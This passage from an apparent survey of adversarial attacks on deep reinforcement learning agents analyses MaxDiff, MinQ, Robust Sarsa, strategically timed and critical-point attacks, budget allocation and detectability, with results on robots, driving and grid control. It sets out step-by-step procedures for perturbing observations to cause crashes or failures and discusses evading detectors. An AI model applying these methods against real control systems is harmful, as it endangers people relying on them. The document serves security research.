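so the attacker moves the average action as far as it can, relative to the victim's own randomness. There is one technical difficulty. At $x' = x$ the divergence is at its minimum, zero, and its gradient is zero too, so an ordinary gradient method would never leave the starting point. Zhang and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to the gradient:

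1. Start from the true observation.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence and add random noise to it.
3. Take a small step in the resulting direction, and clip the result to the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, and show the victim the last observation.

The idea for this loss comes from a theorem in the same paper. For a victim with policy $\pi$ facing the strongest attacker $h$,

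$$\max_s \big[V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi_h}(s)\big] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{x' \in B(s)} \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|x')\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] \max |R|.$$

TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The theorem is useful to a defender because it shows that if no allowed perturbation changes the victim's action probabilities much, no attacker can do much harm. It is less useful to an attacker, since a large distance makes a large loss possible but doesn't guarantee it. The bound is also very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is 19,802 times the largest reward, while the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only when the distance is below about 0.01.

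Zhang and colleagues tested MaxDiff on PPO agents in MuJoCo. They set $L_\infty$ budgets on the scaled observations and averaged returns over 50 episodes. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, MaxDiff lowered the return from 5270.6 to 1140.3 at $\epsilon = 0.075$, while random noise did no harm. On Hopper, MaxDiff lowered the return from 3167.6 to 1505.2, while random noise lowered it only to 2915.2. But on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, MaxDiff at $\epsilon = 0.05$ lowered the return only from 4619.5 to 4469.1, about as much as random noise, which lowered it to 4480.0.

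### Why a changed action need not cost reward

Robust Sarsa lowered the same Walker2d agent's return to 913.7 with the same $\epsilon$ as MaxDiff, so the agent was not hard to harm within the budget. Evidently, either MaxDiff changed the agent's actions in ways that did little harm, or its search failed to find large changes.

*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much attacks changed the actions of DreamerV3, an agent that keeps a running internal summary of what it has seen and uses it to choose actions. The agents saw 64-by-64-pixel colour images, and the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 24 levels out of 255, starting after the first 200 of 1,000 steps. On a walking task, MaxDiff produced an average divergence of 0.753 between the clean and attacked action distributions but reduced the return by only 1.8%, from 952.3 to 934.7. DAPGD, a 2025 attack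 that also targets the agent's action distribution, produced almost the same divergence, 0.775, but reduced the return by 18.8%. PA-AD produced a much larger divergence, 1.35, and reduced the return by 17.4%.

In Pong, by contrast, MaxDiff lowered the score from 21 to 7 with a divergence of just 0.155, and only one of the other five attacks did more damage. Wang and colleagues ran only five episodes per attack and report no measure of spread, so small differences between attacks could easily be due to chance. The gap between 1.8% and 18.8% at almost equal divergence is harder to explain that way.

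A walking agent can stay upright despite many errors in its joint forces, and an error at one step may undo the error before it. Divergence measures how much the action probabilities have changed, but not whether the change favors actions with very negative advantages.

Researchers still use both untargeted objectives as baselines. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library for testing agents, includes FGSM, PGD and a method that changes only the two most influential inputs at each iteration. All three attacks increase a loss on the victim's policy. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares against MaxDiff, which uses the squared distance between the clean and perturbed actions as its loss, and describes it as "reward- and cost-agnostic". An agent that does well against these attacks either resists changes to its actions or happened to suffer changes that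 did little harm. These are different kinds of safety, and they can't be distinguished from the return alone.

### MinQ

An attacker who wants to avoid cheap changes can consult the action values. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, define the worst action in a state as the one with the lowest value, $a_w = \arg\min_a Q(s,a)$, and look for the observation that makes it most likely:

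$$\min_{x' \in B(s)} -\log \pi(a_w|x').$$

In the example with three actions, this attack chooses B because the third action is worth 0. If the third action were worth 9.9, the second action would be the worst and the attack would choose A.

The worst action may be out of reach within the budget, and an attacker who aims only at that action may then change nothing. The procedure that Pattanaik and colleagues give for double DQN, a variant of DQN that corrects overestimated values, deals with this by checking what each candidate achieves:

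1. Find $a_w$ for the true state.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the true observation, after a softmax has turned the action values into probabilities.
3. Draw several random step lengths, and move the observation against the gradient by each of them.
4. For each candidate, find the action the victim would take, and look up that action's value in the true state.
5. Show the victim the candidate whose action has the lowest value.

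If the worst action is unreachable, the search settles for the worst one it happens to find.

Pattanaik and colleagues compared four attacks on two small control tasks, cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and mountain car (driving an underpowered car out of a valley). The gradient attack with the value check lowered the return the most, followed by random noise with the same check. Both beat MinBest and a version of the gradient attack that followed the gradient without the check.

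The advantage in cart-pole probably came from trying several candidates and checking their values, rather than from the new loss. Cart-pole has only two actions, left and right, so lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other, and MinBest and MinQ push the observation in the same direction. The success of random noise also supports this explanation, but it is unlikely to carry over to images. A cart-pole observation has four numbers, so a random direction often lies fairly close to the gradient. With 28,224 inputs, the typical component of a random direction along the gradient is 1/168 of its length.

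For continuous actions there is no list of actions to search, so the attacker follows the gradient of the value through the policy. Pattanaik and colleagues differentiated $Q(x', \pi(x'))$, in which the false observation appears twice. Minimising this finds an observation of a state in which the victim would be in trouble. But the victim is still in $s$. Zhang and colleagues corrected the objective to

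$$\min_{x' \in B(s)} Q\big(s, \pi(x')\big),$$

where the perturbation can lower the value only by changing the action, and found the corrected attack more successful. It remains in use: in their 2026 experiments on HalfCheetah, Schott and colleagues passed the gradient from the value network back through the policy network to find the perturbation.

### Why the victim's value network can mislead the attacker

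MinQ relies on the victim's Q network, and Pattanaik and colleagues assume that its values are close to optimal. Zhang and colleagues question this because the network may have learned poor estimates, or its estimates may change sharply with small changes in input, so that the gradient gives no useful direction. They also note that a victim with a separate policy network uses the Q network only during training, not to act. An attack that fails because of a bad Q network doesn't show that the policy is safe.

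A related problem is that a value network learns from the actions the agent tried, and late in training most of those are good. The attacker needs value estimates for the bad actions, which the network has trained on least.

Agents trained with PPO or TRPO have no Q network, only an estimate of the state value $V(s)$. Some attacks on them search for the observation with the lowest $V(x')$. This repeats the mistake in the uncorrected objective, because an observation of a hopeless state may well prompt the victim to take an action that is sensible in its true state. Against Zhang and colleagues' PPO agents, this attack left the return almost unchanged on Walker2d and Humanoid but lowered it to 1799.0 on Hopper. These numbers are sometimes listed as results for the critic attack, another name for MinQ, but they don't measure how strong MinQ is with a good estimate of $Q$.

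Despite this objection, lowering the estimated value of the false observation can work against some victims. Wang and colleagues' attack on DreamerV3 does this, and it did more damage than the five attacks they compared it with, causing a 26.1% loss on the walking task and a Pong score of 3. They first ran a value-lowering attack on 600 frames and extracted the 32 directions in pixel space that best summarise its perturbations. During the real attack, they searched only within those directions and smoothed the perturbation over time. The loss on the walking task was 12.6% when they searched all the pixels frame by frame instead, and 6.9% when they used 32 random directions. The attack may work because DreamerV3's policy and value networks take the same internal summary as input, so a perturbation that corrupts it for one also corrupts it for the other.

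### Robust Sarsa

Zhang and colleagues' answer is to train a new value function for the attack. The victim's policy is fixed, so an attacker who can watch the victim play can estimate $Q^\pi$ without its value network. Sarsa is a standard way to do this, named after the data it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. For each observed transition $(s_i, a_i, r_i, s_i', a_i')$, the value of the first action should equal the reward plus the discounted value of the next action. Robust Sarsa adds a second term:

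$$L = \sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s_i',a_i') - Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat a \in B(a_i)} \big[Q(s_i,\hat a) - Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2.$$

The first sum makes the estimates consistent with the rewards the victim received. The second penalises a value function that changes sharply when the action changes slightly. $B(a_i)$ contains the actions close to $a_i$, for instance those within 0.05 when actions range from 0 to 1.

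The penalty smooths out narrow dips that a badly fitted value function can have but the true value doesn't. Suppose the victim's action is a force of 0.50, and the attacker can shift it to anything between 0.40 and 0.60. The true value falls steadily as the force drops, so the attacker's best choice is 0.40. If the fitted function has a false dip at 0.52, the gradient leads the attacker there instead, and the attack changes the force by 0.02 and does no harm.

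The whole attack has two phases:

1. Run the victim without an attack, collect transitions and train $Q$ on the loss above. The set $B(a_i)$ starts at zero size and grows during training. An exact search for its worst action would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues minimise an upper bound on the penalty instead.
2. At test time, use the new $Q$ in the corrected objective, and take several gradient steps on each observation.

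Only the second phase needs the gradients of the victim's policy. The table gives the average returns of the ordinary PPO agents.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3167.6 | 4619.5 | 5270.6 |
| Sarsa without the penalty | 2757.0 | 2224.7 | 716.4 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779.4 | 913.7 | 1036.0 |
| Robust Sarsa combined with MaxDiff | 733.8 | 926.8 | 884.1 |

(Zhang and colleagues give the Hopper budget as 0.075 in one place and 0.05 in another, for the same Robust Sarsa result.)

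The penalty makes the attack much stronger on Hopper and Walker2d but seems to weaken it on Humanoid. Results are also mixed for agents trained with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which outputs one exact action instead of a distribution. On a pendulum-balancing task, Sarsa without the penalty did not lower the return from 1000, while Robust Sarsa lowered it to 92. On Walker2d, the two attacks left similar returns of 951 and 959. A strong penalty may reduce real differences between actions as well as false ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried several values of $\lambda$ and kept the value function that produced the lowest return, so each Robust Sarsa figure is the strongest result from several attempts.

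Robust Sarsa also beat MaxDiff on all three PPO agents, but that ranking doesn't always hold. Qiaoben and colleagues tested a different PPO agent on Walker2d, at three times the budget, and found MaxDiff more damaging than Robust Sarsa.

### When the worst action leads away from the worst outcome

Even a perfect estimate of $Q^\pi$ can mislead the attacker. Qiaoben and colleagues' grid world shows this most simply for untargeted attacks. Their Proposition 1 states that there is a decision process in which an attacker that makes an untargeted attack at every step cannot cause the lowest possible return, whichever optimal policy the victim has. The proof uses a square where the best and worst routes both move right. An optimal victim moves right there with probability 1, and the most damaging attacker must keep that probability at 1, but an untargeted attack lowers it.

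This assumes the budget is large enough to change the victim's behaviour on that square. If the victim always takes its top-rated action, and no allowed observation changes which action that is, the victim still moves right and the argument doesn't apply.

Reducing the grid to two decisions makes the role of the budget easier to see. On the first square, moving right leads to a fork, and moving down ends the game with a reward of 0. At the fork, the victim's usual choice earns +1 and the other choice earns −1. Suppose the attacker needs a budget of 0.10 to flip the first decision and 0.03 to flip the second.

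| Budget | Return under an attack at every step | Return under the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | +1 | +1 |
| From 0.03 to just under 0.10 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.10 or more | 0 | −1 |

With the middle budget, the attacker tries to disturb the first move but fails, and this failure helps it. With a larger budget it succeeds, and the victim ends the game at 0 without reaching the fork. The best attack does not disturb the first move at any budget.

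Proposition 1 is about untargeted attacks, but worst-action attacks also fail in this small game. The victim values moving right on the first square at +1, because it would then choose correctly at the fork, and moving down at 0. Down is therefore the worst action, so both MinQ and Robust Sarsa push the victim towards it.

The error lies in what Qiaoben and colleagues call the pessimistic assumption:

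$$Q^{\pi_h}(s,a) \approx Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The attacker wants to know what an action is worth to a victim that will remain under attack, which is the left-hand side. MinQ and Robust Sarsa use the right-hand side, the value of the action if the victim plays undisturbed from the next step on. The assumption is pessimistic from the attacker's point of view, because it supposes that the rest of the attack will achieve almost nothing. The immediate reward is the same on both sides, so the difference between them is

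$$Q^{\pi_h}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^{\pi_h}(s') - V^{\pi}(s')\big].$$

The error from this assumption is zero if the attacker perturbs only once. It is small if later perturbations seldom change anything, or if the discount factor gives future rewards little weight. It is largest when the attack continues and succeeds, as in Pong, where a victim that would have won by 21 points loses by 21.

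A large error does not always lead to a bad choice, though, because the attacker only needs to rank the actions. If the victim will lose 1,000 points to the rest of the attack whichever action it takes now, every value is wrong by the same amount and the ranking is still right. The choice goes wrong when an action that looks good now leads to states where the attacker can do much more harm. In the small game, the attack at the fork lowers the victim's return by 2 after a move to the right and by nothing after a move down. The ordinary values of the two moves differ by only 1, so the ranking reverses.

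A worst-action attack can't help the victim if its estimates of $Q^\pi$ are exact and it only ever swaps the victim's action for one with a lower value, because every advantage in the sum for the change in return is then zero or negative. Untargeted attacks lack this guarantee. However, a worst-action attack can still leave the victim's return well above the worst possible, even with a smoother estimate of $Q^\pi$ such as Robust Sarsa's. Qiaoben and colleagues instead assume that the attacked victim will behave like a deceptive policy, one trained to earn the lowest possible return.

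### A test on voltage control

Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, tested a worst-action attack on an agent that runs a simulated 123-node electricity network. The double DQN agent sets the solar inverters, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries every hour. Its reward penalises voltages away from their normal level, device switching and power losses. The attacker falsifies only the voltage readings, each by up to 0.1, to push the agent towards the action with the lowest estimated value. Chung and Zhang tested the attack with FGSM and with 20-step PGD, over 50 simulated days each.

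| | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return per day | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 |
| Average drop in estimated action value | – | 0.93 | 1.88 |
| Voltage violations in total | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |

A worst-action attack tries to lower the estimated value of the agent's action. PGD lowered it twice as much as FGSM did, but the agent's return fell further under FGSM, by 3.4. If the Q network were a reliable guide to the return under attack, the return should have fallen further under PGD. Chung and Zhang don't report the spread of the returns, so the difference may be partly chance, but there is no sign that doubling the drop in estimated value reduced the return any further.

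PGD did cause more violations than FGSM, meaning voltages more than 5% away from normal. Chung and Zhang take this as evidence that PGD follows the agent's value function more closely. But the value function estimates the reward, which also depends on the size of the deviations, switching and power losses, and a count of violations leaves these out. FGSM may have caused fewer but larger violations, or more switching. The budget of 0.1 was also large. If it is on the same scale as the voltages, where 1 is normal, the attacker could make a normal reading appear 10% off, twice the allowed deviation.

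## Attacks that perturb only at chosen moments

An attack at every step uses most of its perturbations at moments when the choice of action hardly matters, and it can backfire, as in the small game with the fork. In a strategically timed attack, the attacker decides both when to perturb and what to show the victim.

### The preference gap

Lin and colleagues wrote both decisions as one optimisation problem. In an episode of $L$ steps, a switch $b_t$ is 1 if the attacker adds the perturbation $\delta_t$ at step $t$, and 0 if it does nothing:

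$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_L,\;\delta_1,\dots,\delta_L} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{L} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(s_t) = s_t + b_t\delta_t, \quad b_t \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_{t=1}^{L} b_t \le \Gamma.$$

The switches sum to the number of attacked steps, so $\Gamma$ is the step budget, which is assumed to be much smaller than $L$.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a game of realistic length. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to pick 10 steps out of 1,000, and each requires solving a separate continuous optimization problem to find the perturbations. The attacker can't judge the steps one at a time either, because a perturbation that changes the victim's action also changes the states that follow.

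Lin and colleagues therefore use a rule of thumb. They measure how strongly the victim prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a|s) - \min_a \pi(a|s).$$

The attacker perturbs when $c(s_t) \ge \beta$. The idea is that a well-trained agent has a strong preference only when the choice matters. For a DQN, they use a softmax of the action values, as Huang and colleagues did:

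$$c(s) = \max_a p(a|s) - \min_a p(a|s), \qquad p(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_k e^{Q(s,k)/T}}.$$

They set the temperature $T$ to 1. For two actions whose values differ by $d$, the gap is then $\tanh(d/2)$, which is 0.05 for a difference of 0.1, 0.46 for a difference of 1 and 0.9999 for a difference of 10. A threshold that works in one game may therefore be useless in another with larger rewards. The threshold also controls the number of attacked steps only indirectly, because an episode with many large gaps triggers many attacks. An attacker with a strict limit $\Gamma$ on attacked steps would have to count them and stop at the limit.

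At the chosen steps, the attacker tries to make the victim take its least preferred action. Lin and colleagues compute the perturbation with a method by Carlini and Wagner (2016), which searches for a small change that switches the network's output to a named target. They stopped the search once the largest pixel change was below 0.007, or about 1.8 grey levels. (The enchanting attack in the same paper uses this method to steer the victim to a chosen state.)

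### How many steps the attack needs

Lin and colleagues ran the attack on DQN and A3C agents in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. They varied $\beta$ to find the smallest share of steps they could attack while reducing the reward as much as an attack at every step. This share averaged 25%. They show results for individual games only as curves, and the one difference they describe is that the DQN agents were more vulnerable than the A3C agents in most games, but not in Pong.

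In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reran the timed attack on A3C agents as a baseline for their own methods. It needed 6 steps in Pong (9.0% of the total), 5 in Breakout (4.5%), and about 80 of 400 in TORCS, a car-racing simulator (20%). The Atari percentages imply totals of only about 67 and 111 steps, which is much too short for a whole game of Pong, so these counts probably refer to a single point or life.

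Later papers disagree about what kind of attack this is. Qiaoben and colleagues list it as a timed untargeted attack, where "untargeted" means that it leads the victim to a suboptimal action rather than the worst one. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats their three categories. But Lin and colleagues' attack does target a specific action, the one the victim least prefers. Against a DQN, that is the action with the lowest estimated value, so the attack is a worst-action attack, like MinQ, at selected steps. Against an A3C agent, it is the action with the lowest probability, which need not be the worst.

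### Other ways to choose the moment

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, used the victim's state value as the trigger. Their attacker perturbs a frame when $V(s)$ is above 1.4, on the reasoning that the victim is then close to earning a reward. They compared three schedules against an A3C agent playing Pong, using FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.001$:

- Perturbing every tenth frame did little damage, with an average of 125 perturbed frames per episode.
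- Perturbing frames with a high value was much more effective, with an average of 120.
- Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between worked as well as computing one for every frame.

The first two schedules use almost the same number of perturbations, so the difference must come from the timing. The third reduces computation but not the number of attacked steps. Its results also show that a perturbation made for one frame can still work several frames later.

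But a high value can be a poor sign of a critical moment. The victim's value is high after the ball has passed the opponent, when the victim's next move changes nothing. The value may be low when the ball is about to pass the victim's own paddle, even though that move decides the point. The trigger worked in Pong, the only game tested, perhaps because the victim's value estimates rise as it lines up a winning shot.

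Sun, Zhang and colleagues instead predict what an attack would lead to. Their critical-point attack needs a model of the environment, which they train on recorded transitions to predict the next state from the current state and action. For the Atari games, the model predicts the contents of the console's memory instead of the picture. At each step, the attacker does the following:

1. Predict the state $M$ steps ahead if the victim plays undisturbed.
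2. For every possible sequence of $N$ actions, predict the state $M$ steps ahead if the victim takes those actions first and then plays normally.
3. Compute the damage $|T(s'_{t+M}) - T(s_{t+M})|$, where $T$ measures how dangerous a state is.
4. If the damage for some sequence exceeds a threshold $\Delta$, force that sequence with targeted perturbations. Otherwise wait one step and start again.

In TORCS, $T$ is the car's distance from the centre of the track. In Pong and Breakout, it is the distance between paddle and ball, multiplied by the probability that the ball is heading for the agent's edge. A person has to design such a measure for each task. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tried predicted reward instead, but the predictions became inaccurate over longer horizons. The search also grows quickly with $N$. Pong has six actions, so there are 36 possible sequences of two steps and about 60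 million of ten.

The attack needed to perturb two steps in Pong and Breakout and one in TORCS. In TORCS, the attacker tried 200 steering angles, looked three steps ahead, and predicted with 81.5% accuracy which attacks would make the car crash.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues compare their two-step attack with the 120 steps that Kos and Song needed, but the two counts don't seem to cover the same amount of play. Kos and Song made 125 perturbations when they perturbed every tenth frame, so their episodes lasted about 1,250 steps. Their 120 perturbations are 9.6% of that, close to the 9.0% for the timed attack in Pong. If the two-step attack wins one point, taking all 21 points would need 42 steps. That is still far fewer than 120, but by a factor of about 3 rather than 60.

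The antagonist attack doesn't use the hand-made measure of danger. A second agent, the antagonist, observes the state and outputs a number $p$ and a target action. If $p$ is above 0.5 and the attacker has steps left, it perturbs the observation to produce the target action. The antagonist's reward is the negative of the victim's, so it learns both the timing and the target from their effect on the return. The attack needed 3 steps in Pong and Breakout, 1 in Hopper, 2 in the pendulum task, 3 in Walker2d and 5 in HalfCheetah. It needed the extra step in Pong and Breakout because it learns without knowledge of the game. Another reason may be that the antagonist doesn't observe how many steps it has left, which matters because an attacker with one step left should be more selective than one with five.

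These low counts assume that the attacker can force any action. Sun, Zhang and colleagues use Carlini and Wagner's method because it can mislead a network on every input, but the method sets no fixed limit on the perturbation and only tries to keep it small. Under a tight $\epsilon$, the attacker could not force some of the target actions and would need to perturb more steps or choose other moments.

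In *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qiaoben, Zhou and colleagues (2021) present a tentative-frame attack for continuous control tasks, which keeps the perturbation method fixed and trains only the choice of frames to perturb. They found that it did more damage than perturbing every frame, so some perturbations in the every-frame attack must have helped the victim.

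### One budget for a window of time

The attacks described so far either perturb a step or leave it alone. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) lets the attacker divide one total budget $B$ among the steps of a time window of length $H$. The attacker changes the victim's actions directly, for instance by tampering with a motor, so it doesn't have to deceive the victim. An attacker that perturbs observations would face the same problem of dividing the budget, but Lee and colleagues leave that case to future work.

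They measure the total with a mixed norm, which takes one norm within each step and another across the steps:

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert = \Big(\sum_{k} \lVert \delta_k \rVert_q^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \le B.$$

Suppose the attacker changes a lander's two engine commands by (0.3, 0.4) at one step, by nothing at the next, and by (0.6, 0.8) at a third. With $q = 2$, the sizes of the three changes are 0.5, 0 and 1. With $p = 1$ the mixed norm is their sum, 1.5, and with $p = 2$ it is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1^2} = 1.12$. Limiting the mixed norm with $p = 1$ sets a total budget of the kind defined earlier, applied to actions.

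The look-ahead attack plans afresh at every step:

1. Simulate the victim and the environment to the end of the window, and compute a gradient perturbation for each step.
2. Project the list of their sizes onto the budget $B$, which gives each step its own allowance.
3. Shrink each perturbation to its allowance, and apply only the one for the current step.
4. Subtract its size from $B$, shorten the window by one step, and repeat. When the window is over, start a new one with a full budget.

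Whether the attack picks moments depends on $p$. If the perturbation sizes at three steps are 5, 3 and 1 and the budget is 4, projection with $p = 1$ subtracts 2 from each and sets negative results to zero. This leaves 3, 1 and 0, so the attacker skips the last step. With $p = 2$, projection multiplies all three by the same factor and leaves 3.4, 2.0 and 0.7, so the attacker skips none.

Lee and colleagues compared this look-ahead attack with a myopic attack that may spend $B/H$ at each step. They tested both on a PPO agent in Lunar Lander, with windows of 5 or 10 steps and budgets of 3, 4 or 5. The look-ahead attack generally lowered the reward more, and with a budget of 3 over 5 steps, only the look-ahead attack worked. Its advantage shrank at larger budgets because both attacks approached the most damage they could do. In one episode, the lander touched down, took off again and hovered,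 burning fuel, until time ran out.

The attacker's foresight is limited because the simulation follows the victim's unperturbed actions. The attacker therefore plans for states the victim would reach without an attack, and replanning corrects this only one step at a time. The gradient comes from the victim's action values or, for PPO, from the probability of its actions, rather than from the true reward. The method also requires a simulator that the attacker can reset to the current state at every step.

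### Choosing inputs as well as moments

STAR, from Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concentrates the perturbation on particular inputs, and the choice of inputs changes with the state. A network outputs a mask $M(s)$, which is 1 for inputs that matter in state $s$ and 0 for the rest. The false observation is

$$h(s) = s + \epsilon\, m(s)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(s',a)\big), \qquad m(s) = wM(s) + (1-w)\big(1-M(s)\big),$$

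where $s'$ is the true observation plus a little noise, and the weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. With $w = 0.75$, the inputs that matter change by $0.75\epsilon$ and the others by $0.25\epsilon$. STAR therefore perturbs every step, and a step budget would count it as a full-time attack.

The mask network is trained with reinforcement learning to lower the victim's return. Its objective also includes an entropy term that favours definite choices by both the attacker and the attacked victim. Zhang, Duan and colleagues derive this term from the information the perturbation shares with the state and the victim's action, and they expect it to lead the victim to visit more states, including vulnerable ones.

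They support the design with a necessary and a sufficient condition for a successful attack, but neither is very useful. Both depend on the sum of the changes in the action probabilities. Because the probabilities sum to 1 before and after an attack, this sum is always zero. The necessary condition therefore holds for any attack, and the sufficient condition holds only if the attack leaves the victim's action probabilities unchanged.

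The case for STAR therefore depends on its experimental results. Zhang, Duan and colleagues tested it on PPO agents controlling two simulated four-legged robots, with 20 episodes per attack. The strongest baseline was DI²-FGSM, an iterated gradient attack.

| Robot and budget | Reward per step without attack | DI²-FGSM | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliengo, $\epsilon = 0.025$ | 0.941 | 0.674 | 0.622 |
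| ANYmal, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 1.141 | 0.782 | 0.714 |

STAR lowered Aliengo's reward by 33.9%, against 28.4% for the baseline, and ANYmal's by 37.4%, against 31.5%. The paper reports 45.4% and 38.2% for ANYmal because it divides ANYmal's losses by Aliengo's clean reward. STAR concentrated on the body's orientation and the front legs, in a rhythm that may follow the robot's steps. The baselines were random noise and gradient attacks, with no timed attack or trained attacker, so the comparison shows little beyond the benefit of choosing which inputs to perturb over treating them all alike.

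### Five perturbations at a junction

Driving suits timed attacks because most of a journey is uneventful and a crash takes only a moment. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against agents that turn left across traffic in a simulator. The attacker may perturb 5 steps in an episode of at most 30. At each step, it chooses whether to attack and which acceleration to induce in the car, and 50 gradient steps are then used to find the perturbation. Unlike the antagonist, this attacker receives the number of attacks it has left as an input. Its training also updates the choice of acceleration only from steps on which it attacked, because the choice had no effect on the other steps.

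Without an attack, a PPO driver never crashed. It crashed in 82.2% of episodes with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03, and in 90.0% with a budget of 0.07. A driver trained with an explicit safety constraint crashed in 3.7% of episodes without an attack, 31.8% with the smaller budget and 61.3% with the larger one. The PPO driver's average speed rose slightly under attack, from 12.97 to 13.40 metres per second, which suggests that the attacker often made it accelerate into a gap that was too small.

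Wei and colleagues reward the attacker for causing collisions rather than for lowering the victim's return. The two aims differ here because the victim earns up to 1 per step for speed and loses only 1 for a crash. An attacker with enough steps might therefore lower the return more by keeping the car at a standstill than by causing a crash, even though a crash is worse for the passengers.

Wei and colleagues don't report testing the same perturbations at five random steps, so the crash rates don't show how much the timing contributed. They cite a 2025 driving attack by Fan and colleagues, which they say matched continuous attacks with only a few perturbations.

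### When a large gap marks the wrong moment

If the attacker makes the victim take action $a'$ at step $t$ and never interferes again, the earlier formula for the change in return from the start simplifies to $\gamma^t A^\pi(s_t, a')$. The best moment to attack is the one with the most negative advantage that the attacker can reach. The preference gap is a proxy for this quantity, and it can be inaccurate in several ways.

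In TORCS, Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that the critical-point attack tended to target steps 105 to 135, where the car was close to a corner and easily lost control. The timed attack tended to target steps 65 to 95, where the car was driving straight. They explain that the car earns more reward on the straight, so the agent strongly prefers some actions over others there, even though a wrong move does little lasting harm.

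Action probabilities are also a poor measure of how much a wrong action would lose. Suppose two actions have values of 10 and 9.99, and the trained policy chooses the better one 99% of the time. The probability gap is 0.98, but the wrong action loses only 0.01. The opposite error can occur in Pong, where several of the six actions do the same thing, as Kos and Song point out. A victim that has to move up may split its probability evenly between two actions that both move the paddle up. The gap is then 0.5, although moving down would lose the point.

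A confident victim is also harder to fool. If the network is roughly linear near the true observation, the perturbation needed to change its choice grows with the difference between its outputs for the two actions. The rule therefore tends to pick the moments when the victim is hardest to fool, and with a small $\epsilon$ the attacker may use up its steps on failed attempts.

Finally, the gap accounts for only one decision at a time. In the game with the fork, suppose $\epsilon$ is large enough to flip both decisions, and the victim is a DQN with exact values. On the first square, the actions are worth +1 and 0, so the gap is 0.46. At the fork, they are worth +1 and −1, so the gap is 0.76. With $\beta = 0.5$, the attacker waits for the fork and the victim ends at −1. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 allows an attack at either decision but makes the attack weaker, because the attacker perturbs on the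 first square and the victim leaves at 0.

### Proposition 2

If the step budget is large enough, a timed untargeted attacker is at least as strong as an ordinary untargeted attacker, because it can perturb every step or leave some alone. In the grid world behind Proposition 1, it could leave the agent unperturbed on the square where the best and worst routes both move right. But Qiaoben and colleagues' Proposition 2 states that there is a decision process in which no timed untargeted attack causes the lowest possible return, whichever optimal policy the victim has.

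The proof uses another grid. On one square, an optimal victim moves right, and the untargeted attack makes it move down instead. The timed attacker can therefore only choose between right and down. The route to the −1 exit leaves the square in a different direction, so the return stays at 0 or above.

Qiaoben and colleagues work through the proof for a single attack algorithm and say that no generality is lost. If the algorithm sends the victim in another direction, they move the −1 exit. This shows that for any one untargeted algorithm, some game defeats it, but the proposition is that one game defeats all of them. An attacker that could choose among three algorithms, each pushing the victim a different way on that square, would find one that leads to the −1 exit, so the grid in the proof would no longer be a counterexample. A larger grid might still defeat all three, but they don't construct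 one.

Like Proposition 1, this one depends on the budget. If no allowed observation makes the victim take the route to −1, even the best attacker can't get the victim to that exit.

The proposition also doesn't cover Lin and colleagues' own attack, even though it appears in their table, because that attack specifies a target action. If only one move leads from the square to the −1 exit, that move has the lowest value, and the timed attack on a DQN would try to make the agent take it.

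### Whether fewer perturbations are harder to detect

Lin and colleagues present their attack as a way to avoid detection. Sun, Zhang and colleagues argue that a victim can easily notice an attack that perturbs too many steps, but neither paper tests a detector. Lee and colleagues leave detectability to future work.

Perturbing fewer frames helps an attack escape a weak detector but hardly helps against a good one. Suppose a detector inspects each frame separately and recognises a perturbed one with probability $d$. If its errors are independent, it misses all of $m$ perturbed frames with probability $(1-d)^m$. With $d = 0.5$, it misses an attack on two frames 25% of the time and an attack on six frames 1.6% of the time. With $d = 0.99$, it catches even an attack on one frame 99% of the time.

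A detector's false alarms can hide a rare attack. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean frames raises about 12 false alarms in a game of 1,250 steps. If the victim reacts only to a larger number of alarms, two perturbed frames will not stand out. But a rare attack also leaves the victim with many clean frames for comparison. Three of the four frames in an Atari agent's observation appear again in the next observation. If the attacker alters all four frames for one step only, a program that compares the two observations will find that the three shared frames differ.

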